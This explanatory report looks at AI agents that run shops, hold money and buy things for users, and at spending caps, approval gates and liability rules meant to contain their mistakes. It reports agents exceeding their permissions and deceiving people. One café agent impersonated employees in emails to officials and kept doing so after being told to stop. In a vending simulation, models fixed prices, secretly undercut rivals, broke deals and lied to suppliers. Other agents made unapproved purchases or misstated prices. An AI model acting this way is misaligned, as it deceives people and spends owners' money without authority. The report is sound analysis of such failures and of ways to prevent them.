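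Mona also ordered too late and missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times. An AI model does nothing between calls, so other software has to start the agent, either on a schedule or when a message arrives. If nothing starts the agent between lunch and a 4 p.m. deadline, it misses the deadline even if it had a good plan that morning. Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for setting its own reminders, but they only help if the agent sets them. It would be safer for a shop's software to start the agent at 2 p.m. on every ordering day.

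More storage for notes won't be enough if the agent doesn't read them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs had to tell Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. The system should add important rules and open orders to the model's context whenever they are relevant, rather than rely on the model to look them up.

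### What the mistakes cost, and who paid

The published losses don't show how much the over-ordering cost. The Star reported that Andon Market had lost $13,000 within its first weeks. By September the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to SFGate. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so if Luna pays the rent from that money, rent alone could explain nearly all of the $40,000 fall. SFGate also reported that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, so the shop might have lost money even without over-ordering candles.

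Mona's actions also burdened the café's staff. When it missed the wholesaler's deadline, it placed expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* adds that Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours. However, Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and Fortune (2026) reported that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities.

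Suppliers had less protection, and most of them hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. When Mona made a mistake, it often sent them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY", asking to cancel or change the order. Mona also sent the police a sketch of the café's planned outdoor seating without ever having seen the street, and the police sent the sketch back. Willison considers experiments like this unethical because they take up the time of people who never agreed to them. He argues that a human should check actions that affect anyone outside the experiment.

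Having a person approve every email would be expensive, and most messages to a wholesaler are harmless. A limit on cancellations would be cheaper. The software could let the agent change one order a week by itself and send any further changes to a person. Owners have little reason to install this limit, though, because the supplier bears most of the cost of a cancelled order. Suppliers can change that by charging for cancellations or refusing orders from the agent.

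Telling the agent to stop doesn't always work. Mona signed emails to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department with the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After Andon Labs told it to stop, Mona signed with another employee's name.

### Whether newer models run shops better

Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. The current version covers one year, with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a skilled person could make about $63,000, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that even the best models earn only a small fraction of this.

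In Andon Labs' latest test, published in the summer of 2026, three recent models ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This balance isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 because the three machines shared the same customers.

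Opus 5 was much harder to take advantage of than Claudius. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 agreed on prices with its rivals while secretly charging less, broke 11 agreements in total and lied to suppliers. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, did worse on Vending-Bench but formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence.

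A price floor doesn't prevent an agent from fixing prices with competitors. A shopkeeper can decide alone never to sell a soda for less than $2, but agreeing on that minimum with the shop next door is usually illegal. The soda is $2 at checkout in both cases, so the checkout software can't detect the agreement. Someone would have to read the agent's messages to competitors to catch it, or the owner could block those messages.

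The score also doesn't show whether an agent makes foolish orders. A model could spend $300 on unwanted napkins and still finish the year with $11,000. A higher balance is some evidence of better overall judgement, but a shop owner also needs to know how bad the worst order was.

Results from the real shops haven't settled the question. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in April that the company would try to use the best model available as new ones came out. Luna predicted a profit within three months. In August it was still running on Sonnet 4.6 and had not made a profit, so its results provide little evidence about newer models.

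Mona was running on Gemini on 27 April, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), and Andon Labs reported most of the mistakes described above a week later. The café's record is also no evidence about models released since then.

Other businesses may soon provide more evidence, because Andon Labs opened a waitlist in September 2026 for Pion, the platform behind its own shops. Pion gives agents access to email, phone, banking and a web browser. Andon Labs calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" on its Y Combinator page, *Andon Labs*, but in its 2025 safety report it promised to keep a person in charge of high-stakes actions until the models and controls were robust enough.

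The first view is partly right, because nobody can read everything that a shop full of agents writes. But the people who stopped the $5 MacBooks only had to decide whether to place one order. A small business using Pion could likewise have a person approve any purchase above, say, $200. For smaller orders, it would still need software that tracks how many candles are already on the way.

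## Agents with their own funds: a $250,000 transfer and a $6,500 cloud bill

Luna, the shop agent, had a debit card, but two other agents in 2026 had more direct access to money. In February, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which held the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, tried to give a stranger about $300 but instead gave him its entire holding of one token. The holding was worth about $250,000 by the agent's own account and more by other accounts. In May, an agent with a login to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, ran up a bill of about $6,500 while trying to scan a small hobbyist network.

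### The gift to a stranger

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he had given it $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he wanted it to turn the money into $1 million and told it to make no mistakes. He also gave it an account on X.

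Strangers soon created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. They put 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, in the agent's wallet. The agent would often buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to someone who had begged for money on X, and post a mocking comment.

On 22 February a user calling himself "treasure David" asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who he said had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR for him and then sent him every LOBSTAR token in the wallet.

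### Pash's explanation and the decimal-point theory

Pash explained the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he posted as pashpashpash. That morning he had found the agent stuck. Its conversation record contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, which the model provider rejected, so every request to the model failed. Pash had to start a new session with an empty conversation.

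OpenClaw keeps some information in files that survive a restart. When a conversation gets too long, it prompts the agent to save anything important to those files before shortening it. The crash bypassed this step, and the agent had never saved a record of its LOBSTAR holding. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it picked up the habit of sending tokens to people who begged for them, but it did not learn that it already owned 52 million LOBSTAR.

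The agent then checked its balance after buying the gift instead of before. It saw 52 million tokens and treated them all as the new purchase. It should have done this subtraction:

tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

As with the café agent's repeat orders, ordinary software could have kept the record. The program that bought the tokens could have passed the exact number directly to the program that sent them.

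People on X spread a different explanation, that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point. 36Crypto called this unverified, but the Czech site SMARTmania reported it as fact. Pash doesn't mention a decimal error or say how many tokens the agent meant to send. The 52,439 figure is very weak evidence for the explanation. It is about the right size, roughly $440 at the price most reports used, but anyone could get it by dividing the real transfer by a thousand.

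According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), the agent made the transfer because it misread a request. Pash says the agent understood the request but misread its own balance, and that nobody had hacked or tricked it. His explanation is the most detailed available and fits his description of OpenClaw's memory, but it depends on session records he controls.

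Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The agent did benefit from the attention, because it received a fee whenever people traded LOBSTAR, and Pash wrote that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. That is a possible motive. However, the blockchain record confirms only the transfer itself, and none of these reports contains evidence that it was staged.

### What the tokens were worth

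The $250,000 figure comes from the agent's post on X, which ForkLog reproduced. In the same post the agent wrote that it had tried to send "four dollars", so its arithmetic deserves little trust. SolanaFloor put the value at about $441,000 and Pash at roughly $450,000. The token's price was also moving quickly. COIN360 reported that it rose from $0.0038 to $0.011, which would value the tokens at about $200,000 to $576,000.

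The recipient got only about $40,000. SolanaFloor reported that he sold everything within about 15 minutes, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) says he sold only part. A paper value multiplies all the tokens by the latest price, but there were probably too few buyers at that price for 5% of the entire supply. If he sold everything, he received about 9% of the $441,000.

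Pash probably couldn't have sold the tokens quickly for much more than $40,000, so that is a better estimate of the loss than $441,000, although a patient seller might have got more. Nearly all the tokens were also a gift from strangers, and the agent had spent only about $300 on this purchase.

### Checks before a transfer that nobody can reverse

The agent could authorise transfers from the wallet without asking anyone. Once the Solana network confirmed a transfer, which usually takes seconds, only the recipient could return the tokens. Quoine could undo its mistaken trades because it controlled the accounts on both sides, but no company had that power here. Pash found out when people started tagging him online. By then a stop control wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already sent the tokens.

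A cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked the mistake while still allowing the agent's usual gifts and the $500 it later paid each of several strangers for completing small tasks. To enforce a dollar cap on a token with a volatile price, the software has to convert each transfer into dollars at a recent price. Coinbase lets customers set a maximum trade size for their agents, according to Boston 25 News, though its terms, like other brokers', leave the customer responsible for the agent's trades.

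The software could reject any transfer of more than 1% of the wallet's holding of a token, which doesn't require knowing the token's price. The intended gift was less than 0.1% of the LOBSTAR in the wallet, so this rule would have allowed it. But an agent stuck in a loop could still give away 63% of its tokens in 100 transfers, each 1% of the remaining balance, so the rule needs a daily limit as well.

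The software could also hold any transfer above $1,000 for a day, notify Pash, and cancel it if he didn't approve. The wait has to come before the software signs the transfer, because it can't be cancelled afterwards. This delay would only have held up a gift, unlike Moonwell's compulsory delay, which held up a repair.

Pash may have thought he could lose at most the original $50,000. A limited balance caps spending only if no more money arrives, but strangers raised this wallet's paper value about tenfold within days. He could have had software move any excess to a second wallet that the agent couldn't use. Like any hard limit, such checks have to run outside the agent, in the software that controls the wallet's key.

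### The bill for scanning DN42

DN42 is a volunteer network where hobbyists practise the routing methods used on the internet. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026) describes an AI agent's attempt to join. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 asked the administrators to register it so it could build an index of the network. It said that its instructions prevented it from writing code in the project's repository, and that its operator's AWS key would expire the following week.

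Volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide. Some worried that it would scan the whole network for open services. Such scans are fairly common on DN42, but participants usually announce them first, let others opt out and keep the traffic reasonable.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent decided it needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, load balancers to spread traffic between servers, and other services. Its goal was to scan at 20 gigabits a second with spare capacity. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

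The agent described this set-up in a template, a file that AWS uses to build a group of servers and services. It then applied the template repeatedly, and AWS built duplicates. After about a day, the operator noticed several charges on their credit card and shut the agent down. The bill came to $6,531.30, and the operator asked the DN42 mailing list for donations. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894.

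The five servers alone can't account for the bill. CloudPrice lists that type at about $2.15 an hour in AWS's Virginia region, so five of them would cost about $259 a day, or 4% of the total. The load balancers and other services must account for some of the rest, and data traffic may too. One of Lan Tian's headings is "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which suggests that some participants were trying to make the agent send more data out of AWS. It is unclear how much that added.

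Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, points out that outsiders can't check the original records, so the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's messages. Despite Lan Tian's title, there is no evidence that the operator literally went bankrupt.

The agent's restrictions applied to the wrong actions. It told the volunteers that it needed explicit permission to write code in a repository, where a mistake would have been easy to undo, but it could rent expensive servers without asking anyone.

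### One large transfer and many small charges

Lobstar Wilde's loss came from one transfer that was more than a thousand times too large. The DN42 agent spent an average of about $4.50 a minute, and each server cost about $2 an hour. A cap of $500 per transaction would have stopped the transfer but probably let through every charge in the cloud bill. The DN42 operator needed a limit on total spending, or on the number and size of the servers.

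The wallet was also prepaid, so Lobstar Wilde could never lose more than it contained. AWS charges for most services after customers use them, so the DN42 agent was spending on credit. If it had continued at the same rate until its key expired a week later, the bill would have reached about $46,000. A low limit on the operator's credit card would not have prevented this, because a declined payment doesn't cancel the debt. AWS could, however, forgive part of the debt.

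### Why a budget alert is not a spending cap

AWS lets customers set a budget and receive an alert when their spending passes it. The budget doesn't cap spending, and the alert can come late because AWS calculates spending from delayed billing data. According to the AWS user guide, which Kelly quotes, budget information updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS updates the underlying billing data at least once a day. In the guide, AWS warns that costs may keep rising after the customer receives a notification.

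The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average, so it would have passed a $100 budget after about 22 minutes. If the alert came 12 hours later, the agent would have spent about another $3,300 by then. If the alert came a full day later, the operator would already have noticed the charges.

AWS can also respond automatically when spending passes a budget. The guide's example is a policy that "denies you the ability to provision additional resources within an account". This policy depends on the same late data, and it doesn't switch off servers that are already running, so the customer needs a separate step to stop them.

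Kelly notes that the public record doesn't show whether the DN42 operator had set up a budget or an alert, so the case can't show that AWS's tools failed. The argument that these tools are too slow to contain a runaway agent is based on AWS's own update times.

InfoQ reports a theft in which the delay also mattered. Attackers stole a three-person agency's access keys and used them to run AI models, which led to a $14,000 AWS charge in one day. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. One practitioner argued that the attackers could have spent the full amount before an automatic budget action took effect.

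AWS attributes the lag to the delay between when a customer uses a service and when AWS bills for it. A company that serves customers from AWS might also prefer an unexpected bill to having its website shut down automatically. That matters much less for an experiment like the DN42 scan, which nobody else relied on.

### Limits that apply when the agent asks for a server

AWS has other controls that don't depend on the bill. A service control policy can prevent an account from using expensive types of server, and a service quota limits how many resources an account can use. AWS checks both when the agent makes a request, so it can refuse to launch a server before there are any charges for it.

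An owner can turn these controls into an approximate cap on server costs:

maximum server cost per day = number of servers allowed × highest hourly price allowed × 24

If the DN42 operator had allowed five servers at up to $2.15 an hour, they would have cost at most about $258 a day. One server at up to five cents an hour would have cost at most $1.20 a day. Load balancers, data traffic and other services need their own limits, or the agent can overspend there instead. It is easier to put the agent in a separate account and block every service it doesn't need.

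Alerts can also arrive sooner if they are triggered by the agent's actions rather than its spending. AWS logs a server launch within minutes, as InfoQ explains, while the cost may not appear until the next day. With a launch alert, the DN42 operator could have learned about the first set of servers before the agent had spent much. Someone would still have had to be awake to act on it, so a launch alert works best alongside a limit on server size.

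Software that tracks what an agent spends on its AI model may not track its cloud bill. Kelly cites Helicone, which can limit model use by cost but doesn't measure the servers an agent rents. Waxell's own budget policy has the same gap. Waxell can also hold an expensive request for human approval, but only if the request passes through its software. An agent that still has its own AWS key can bypass approval.

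Human approval would have taken little effort here, since the operator only had to review one template before the agent used it. The request would have needed to show the likely cost of the whole job. Five servers for $11 an hour might sound reasonable to a beginner, but about $7,800 a month is harder to approve when a $5 server would do. The approval would also have needed to expire after one use of the template to prevent the duplicates.

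After the bill, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", InfoQ reports. According to Kelly, the operator also promised to restart with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits a second. A better agent might have picked a cheaper server, but the restricted key is safer because it is a hard limit.

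## Shopping agents: spending permissions and who pays for a wrong purchase

The DN42 operator was running an experiment, but technology companies now offer agents that shop for ordinary people. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents still make only 0.4% of transactions worldwide, according to NDTV Profit. But some agents have already bought things without permission, and the shopper usually has to pay.

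### Purchases that nobody approved

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. In under ten minutes it spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs and delivery. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, Fowler had asked only for a price comparison, and OpenAI had said that Operator would ask users to confirm before buying anything. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and promised to improve its safeguards.

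It is unclear whether software enforced the confirmation step or OpenAI relied on the model to request confirmation. OpenAI seems more likely to have relied on the model, because software that held every order until Fowler clicked a button would have held this one too.

Andrew Lee, the founder of the automation company Tasklet, described a much larger purchase to CBS News. He said a customer's agent had booked a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos for $30,000, which the customer couldn't afford. Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss*, a Swedish article, retells the story but doesn't report whether the customer paid or managed to cancel. Lee's story is second-hand and harder to check than Fowler's account of the eggs. Lee said that agents are still fundamentally hard to trust with shopping.

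Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, and an employee soon reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Reuters found the complaint among more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". It said that many messages that seemed to contain other people's data were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that it had already fixed the problem, but made-up messages don't explain the Airbnb booking.

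Meta says its AI agent Muse asks permission before sensitive actions such as purchases, according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. A second agent monitors what Muse plans to do and makes it seek authorisation "in certain cases", according to The Standard's *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps*. If the second agent has to recognise which cases need permission, it can miss one, and Muse could then act without approval.

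Muse's users may also disagree with Meta about what they have permitted. Mint describes a man who let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse gave a buyer his address and arranged an evening pickup, and the buyer turned up at his building. The seller said he had never approved this. According to Infostart, a Hungarian news site, Meta replied that he had authorised Muse to send messages in his name.

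Employees also reported that Muse made up the prices of things they bought, which cost them money. If the model writes the message asking for approval, even a careful user can approve a $90 purchase and pay $140. The price in that message should come directly from the shop's checkout.

### What Visa's test found

A test Visa published in November 2026 gives some idea of how often agents buy the wrong thing, which these incidents don't show. In the test, 22 AI models from 12 laboratories each tried 15 shopping tasks three times, for a total of 990 runs. The tasks included buying a TV, a laptop and a personal care appliance.

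The simulated customer shared some requirements only when asked. In one task, the customer wanted a TV and mentioned a relative's brand recommendation and a membership with a supplier. The model had to ask questions to discover the budget and other needs, such as a picture format for family videos. To pass, it had to discover every requirement and make the right decision, which was sometimes to buy nothing.

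The models failed 42.8% of their attempts. The best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Passing a task once did not reliably predict passing it again, as models passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time.

News reports disagree about what the failing models did. NDTV Profit wrote that in more than half of the failed attempts, agents bought products that didn't match the customer's requirements, while Infostart wrote that the models had recommended such purchases. Visa wrote that 54% of failed runs "still ended in the AI making a purchase", and explained that the model either recommended something unsuitable or failed to discover all the requirements.

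"Recommended" is closer to what happened, because Visa hasn't yet tested checkout or payment. Both news reports leave out the runs in which the model chose without asking enough questions, and some of those choices may have suited the customer. In total, 54% of 42.8% is about 23%, so roughly 229 of the 990 runs ended in a purchase that Visa counted as a failure. (Visa's release in Taiwan, as UDN's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成* reports it, gives slightly different figures, with 43.4% of runs failing and 53% of those ending in a purchase.)

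Visa sells services meant to make agents' purchases safer, so a worrying result doesn't hurt its business. But researchers have found similar problems. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tests whether agents can fill a basket within a budget and use coupons correctly. The best model, GPT-5.5, failed nearly 40% of the tasks, although it scored above 83% on each separate type of check. Small errors add up when a task has many conditions. For example, if an agent meets each of ten conditions 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it meets all ten only about 60% of the time.

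*ShopSimulator* (2026) analysed failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in a simulated shop. Nearly 80% of the errors at the "buy now" step were purchases the model made too early, either without confirming the details or after the user had said no. This is a share of errors, not of all purchases, so it doesn't show how often the model ignored a refusal.

A confirmation step should work well against purchases like Fowler's, because anyone who wanted a price comparison will notice a request to pay for eggs. It is less useful against the mistakes in Visa's test. A customer who never mentioned the family videos may not notice that the TV can't play them properly, and will probably click "approve".

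### What the user signs

Payment companies and technology firms are working on ways to record what an agent may buy. Google introduced one of the best known, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which sets rules for the messages that agents, shops and payment companies send one another. Its central record is the mandate, which states what a user has authorised an agent to buy and on what terms. The mandate is digitally signed, so anyone who checks the signature can tell whether the mandate has been changed since.

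Press reports described the first version as having "intent", "cart" and "payment" mandates. The current version, 0.2, has two types, according to the documentation of FARIGATE, a product that checks these records. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers the money. Each can be open, which means it sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, or closed, which means it covers one finished order.

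When the user is present, the purchase works roughly as follows, based on the specification and on a summary by the payments company Eco:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop creates a checkout with the items and the final price.
2. The user sees that checkout and signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for the exact amount.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which is the company that looks after the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet. If a card network is involved, the mandate goes there too. After checking it, the provider gives the agent a credential to pay with.
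4. The agent passes this credential and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the order is the one it created and asks its payment processor to take the money.
5. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which either side can use in a dispute.

This is an approval gate just before the purchase. It also deals with prices the agent makes up, because the user is supposed to see the actual checkout instead of the agent's description of it.

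If the user will be absent for a purchase, they sign open mandates in advance, which can set a budget and list the allowed shops and acceptable items. The agent later finds a product and signs the closed mandates on the user's behalf. AP2 requires that whoever checks a purchase always receives closed mandates, so a shop never has to interpret a vague instruction. The protocol links the mandates, so someone can compare the order with the limits the user signed.

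No company sees every detail of a purchase. The shop sees the items, while the payment mandate, which shows the amount and payment method, goes to the credential provider, the card network and the shop's processor. AP2 doesn't list the bank that issued the card as a recipient, so the bank can presumably check the mandate only if it is also the credential provider or the network passes the details on. Even then, the bank could confirm that a $140 payment is within a $150 budget, but probably not that the shoes are the right size.

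### Visa's version

Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's scheme for agents, puts more of the control in the card system. The cardholder sets instructions such as a spending limit, a list of approved merchants or permitted product categories, and Visa's system is meant to authorise only purchases that follow them (BetaNews, *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026*, 2025). Visa (2026) has also announced that its payment tokens, which stand in for card numbers, will carry more information about who is paying and where.

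The merchant also receives a different main record under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa announced in October 2025 that it had developed the protocol with the internet company Cloudflare to help merchants tell shopping agents from malicious bots. The protocol verifies that a legitimate agent started the transaction on a real consumer's instructions, according to TechCentral's *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa*. That is useful against fraud, but Operator was a legitimate agent working for a real consumer when it bought the eggs. AP2's closed mandates are more helpful for that kind of mistake because they record approval of a particular order.

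Visa's advantage is that a card network can decline a payment, and the agent can't override that decision. Visa also reports that several banks in Europe have completed live purchases by agents using passkeys. Passkeys replace passwords, and people usually unlock them with a fingerprint or face scan. A passkey shows that the right person gave the authority, but not that the agent used it sensibly.

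### What a $150 cap lets through

Suppose a user wants size 9 running shoes. She signs open mandates that let her agent spend up to $150 per order at two shoe shops, then goes to work.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| Size 9 shoes for $180 at a listed shop | The cap blocks it |
| Three pairs for $390 in one order | The cap blocks it |
| Size 9 shoes for $120 at an unknown shop | The merchant list blocks it |
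| Size 6 shoes for $140 at a listed shop | Goes through |
| Size 9 shoes for $140 that the shop won't take back | Goes through |
| Size 9 shoes for $140 that cost $95 at the other listed shop | Goes through |
| Another $140 pair every day for a week | Goes through, for a total of $980 |

A cap of $150 for the whole month would stop the repeated orders, and a list of acceptable items could stop the wrong size. But each extra condition takes the user some effort, and if she has to choose the exact shoe, she might as well buy it herself. A spending limit also doesn't prevent the agent from buying something she already owns. When Anthropic let agents trade on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already had, according to Realtid.

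The same cap would have stopped the $30,000 booking in Davos, but not Operator's egg purchase, which cost only a fifth of the limit. The price of the Airbnb stay isn't public, so it's unclear whether the cap would have stopped it. A rule limiting the agent to refundable purchases would have been more useful in that case, provided the listing stated its refund terms in a form software could check. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent reads everything a booking page shows and still can't tell whether the stay fits the budget.

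A spending cap is best at preventing a disaster, while approval is better at preventing a small unwanted purchase. It makes sense for most shoppers to use both, since they make too few purchases for approval fatigue to be much of a problem.

### Which products ask first

In late 2026, most shopping tools from large companies kept a person involved in purchases. Infostart, retelling an AOL article, reports that ChatGPT Wallet buys only with the user's approval and that OpenAI offers it only to US Pro subscribers. Google's Universal Cart watches prices and stock at several retailers but doesn't buy automatically. Meta says that Muse asks before a purchase, but the Airbnb booking shows that it doesn't always.

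Amazon's Alexa for Shopping is the exception because it can buy a product automatically once the price falls to a level the user has set.

Automatic buying is probably less risky here than it sounds, because the user has already picked the product and the highest acceptable price, which leaves the model little to decide. Requiring approval would also have a bigger drawback than usual, since a sale might end before the user sees the request. The main danger is that the user forgets about the instruction or buys the product elsewhere first. An expiry date and a limit of one item would prevent most of that. Letting an agent buy automatically would be much riskier with an instruction like "find my sister a nice present for under $150".

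In a Visa survey of 2,000 Americans in early 2026, 60% said they would not let an agent spend any amount without prior approval, according to The Paypers' *Visa B2AI report*. People don't always do what they tell surveys they would do, but a shop or an AI company that asks for approval before each purchase is unlikely to annoy most of its customers.

Some retailers impose their own limits on agents. NDTV Profit reports that Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but require a person to check out. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, citing privacy and security risks and saying that Muse doesn't identify itself as a bot. Amazon also has a commercial reason, since it earned more than $68 billion from advertising last year, and agents don't look at adverts the way people do.

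### When a charge counts as authorised

US federal rules let consumers dispute unauthorised credit card charges and certain billing errors. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, meaning use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. This rule works well when a thief steals the card number.

An agent's mistake is different because the cardholder gave the agent access to the card. KSL reports that Bank of America, Capital One and other banks have warned customers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping agents, and say the customer may be responsible for a charge if an authorised agent misunderstood. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to a person you give your card to. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still considers the payment authorised.

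Visa seems to take a similar view. Its head of risk for Southern and East Africa told reporters that existing Visa rules apply, and that the consumer remains the originating party whether a person or an agent starts the payment.

It is harder to say what should happen when the user told the agent not to buy. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the customer's account, the AI company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

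The shop may have accepted the order because the agent held a valid access token, a digital pass to the customer's account, which the customer might have approved weeks earlier for a different purchase. The customer has a good argument that the agent had no actual authority to buy the shirt, but the shop can reply that the agent appeared to have authority. The case should be easier under AP2, because a customer who only wanted a search would not have signed a mandate. But an old open mandate for "clothes under $150" would recreate the problem, so open mandates should expire quickly.

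*Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that an agent's own record may be the only evidence of the terms a shop showed it when it decided to buy. Agents sometimes invent details, so a copy of the page saved by ordinary software would be better evidence than the model's account.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the different companies' records.

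### The error rule in section 10

Another US law may let a shopper reverse the purchase itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute that 49 states have adopted. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read section 10(2) as allowing a shopper to reverse a transaction if the shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. A company can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

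This gives a company a strong reason to offer a confirmation step. If an agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one without asking, the customer may be able to undo the purchase. If the agent shows the order first and the customer approves it, the customer can no longer use section 10(2) to undo it. Stern and Greenwood add that a customer who passes up the chance to correct an order has arguably adopted it as their own.

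However, Stern and Greenwood's reading may be too generous to shoppers. The section's wording covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent. It clearly fits a customer who types 100 instead of 1 into a shop's automated checkout. In the mugs example, the error came from the customer's own agent rather than the customer. A court could decide that this agent counts as "another person's" because the AI company built and runs it, but the sale is with the shop. Stern and Greenwood call the law's effects largely untested.

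To use this right, the customer also has to report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. Fowler could have tried this argument because Operator never gave him the chance to stop the order, but eating the eggs would have ruled it out.

It is also unclear what counts as a chance to correct an error. An agent could buy immediately and give the user an hour to cancel. That might be enough for shoes, but it would be useless if the user was asleep or the agent had booked a hotel that didn't allow cancellation. Asking the user to confirm before payment is safer for both sides.

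If section 10(2) doesn't apply, the buyer can still argue mistake, as Quoine did in Singapore. The usual US rule can release a buyer if the seller had reason to know about the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, though it might if the agent left a note mentioning the conference in Texas. The buyer loses if they accepted the risk of such mistakes, and many companies try to put that risk on buyers through their terms.

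### What companies promise to cover

Meta's terms hold users responsible for what Muse does, and Best Buy's terms hold customers responsible for what their agents do. Best Buy's terms are understandable, because a shop can't see what a customer told the agent. Meta has a weaker case because it designs the confirmation step, so it can do much more than its users to prevent unapproved bookings. It would have a stronger reason to prevent them if it had to pay for them.

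American Express covers eligible charges that result from an agent's error. Kiplinger described it in November 2026 as the only credit card provider to offer protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The payment company Stripe also covers certain purchases made through its Link wallet. Both companies limit their coverage, so shoppers should check whether it applies to their particular agent before relying on it.

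This kind of protection is probably affordable while agents make few purchases, and it may be better than making each customer argue about authority and mistake over $31.43. But customers may become careless about what they let an agent buy. American Express could limit that by refusing to cover orders the customer had explicitly approved, and the company would then also benefit from a good confirmation step.

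For everyone else, a dedicated account with a limited balance is a good precaution, and Kiplinger's article recommends one. It limits the loss even if the bank, the shop and the AI company all refuse to pay.

### Brokers' terms for trading agents

Several US brokers and trading platforms let customers connect AI agents that can trade. Finder, a comparison site, read five companies' disclosures after Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer and found that all of them leave the risk of bad trades with the customer. Boston 25 News published the comparison. The companies differ more in the controls they offer:

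- Robinhood requires a separately funded account and sends a notification for each trade. Its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did.
- Public has the customer approve each agent before it starts.
- SoFi's customers set trading rules in advance and can test them on past market data.
- Coinbase uses a separate sub-account, where the customer can limit the total capital and the assets that the agent may trade.
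- Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account, and its disclosures describe no separate one.

Robinhood's separate account is more useful than its notifications, because a notification can't undo a trade. Public's approval step is also limited. It covers the agent and not its individual trades, so a customer could approve a sensible-looking agent and lose money on a mistaken order months later.

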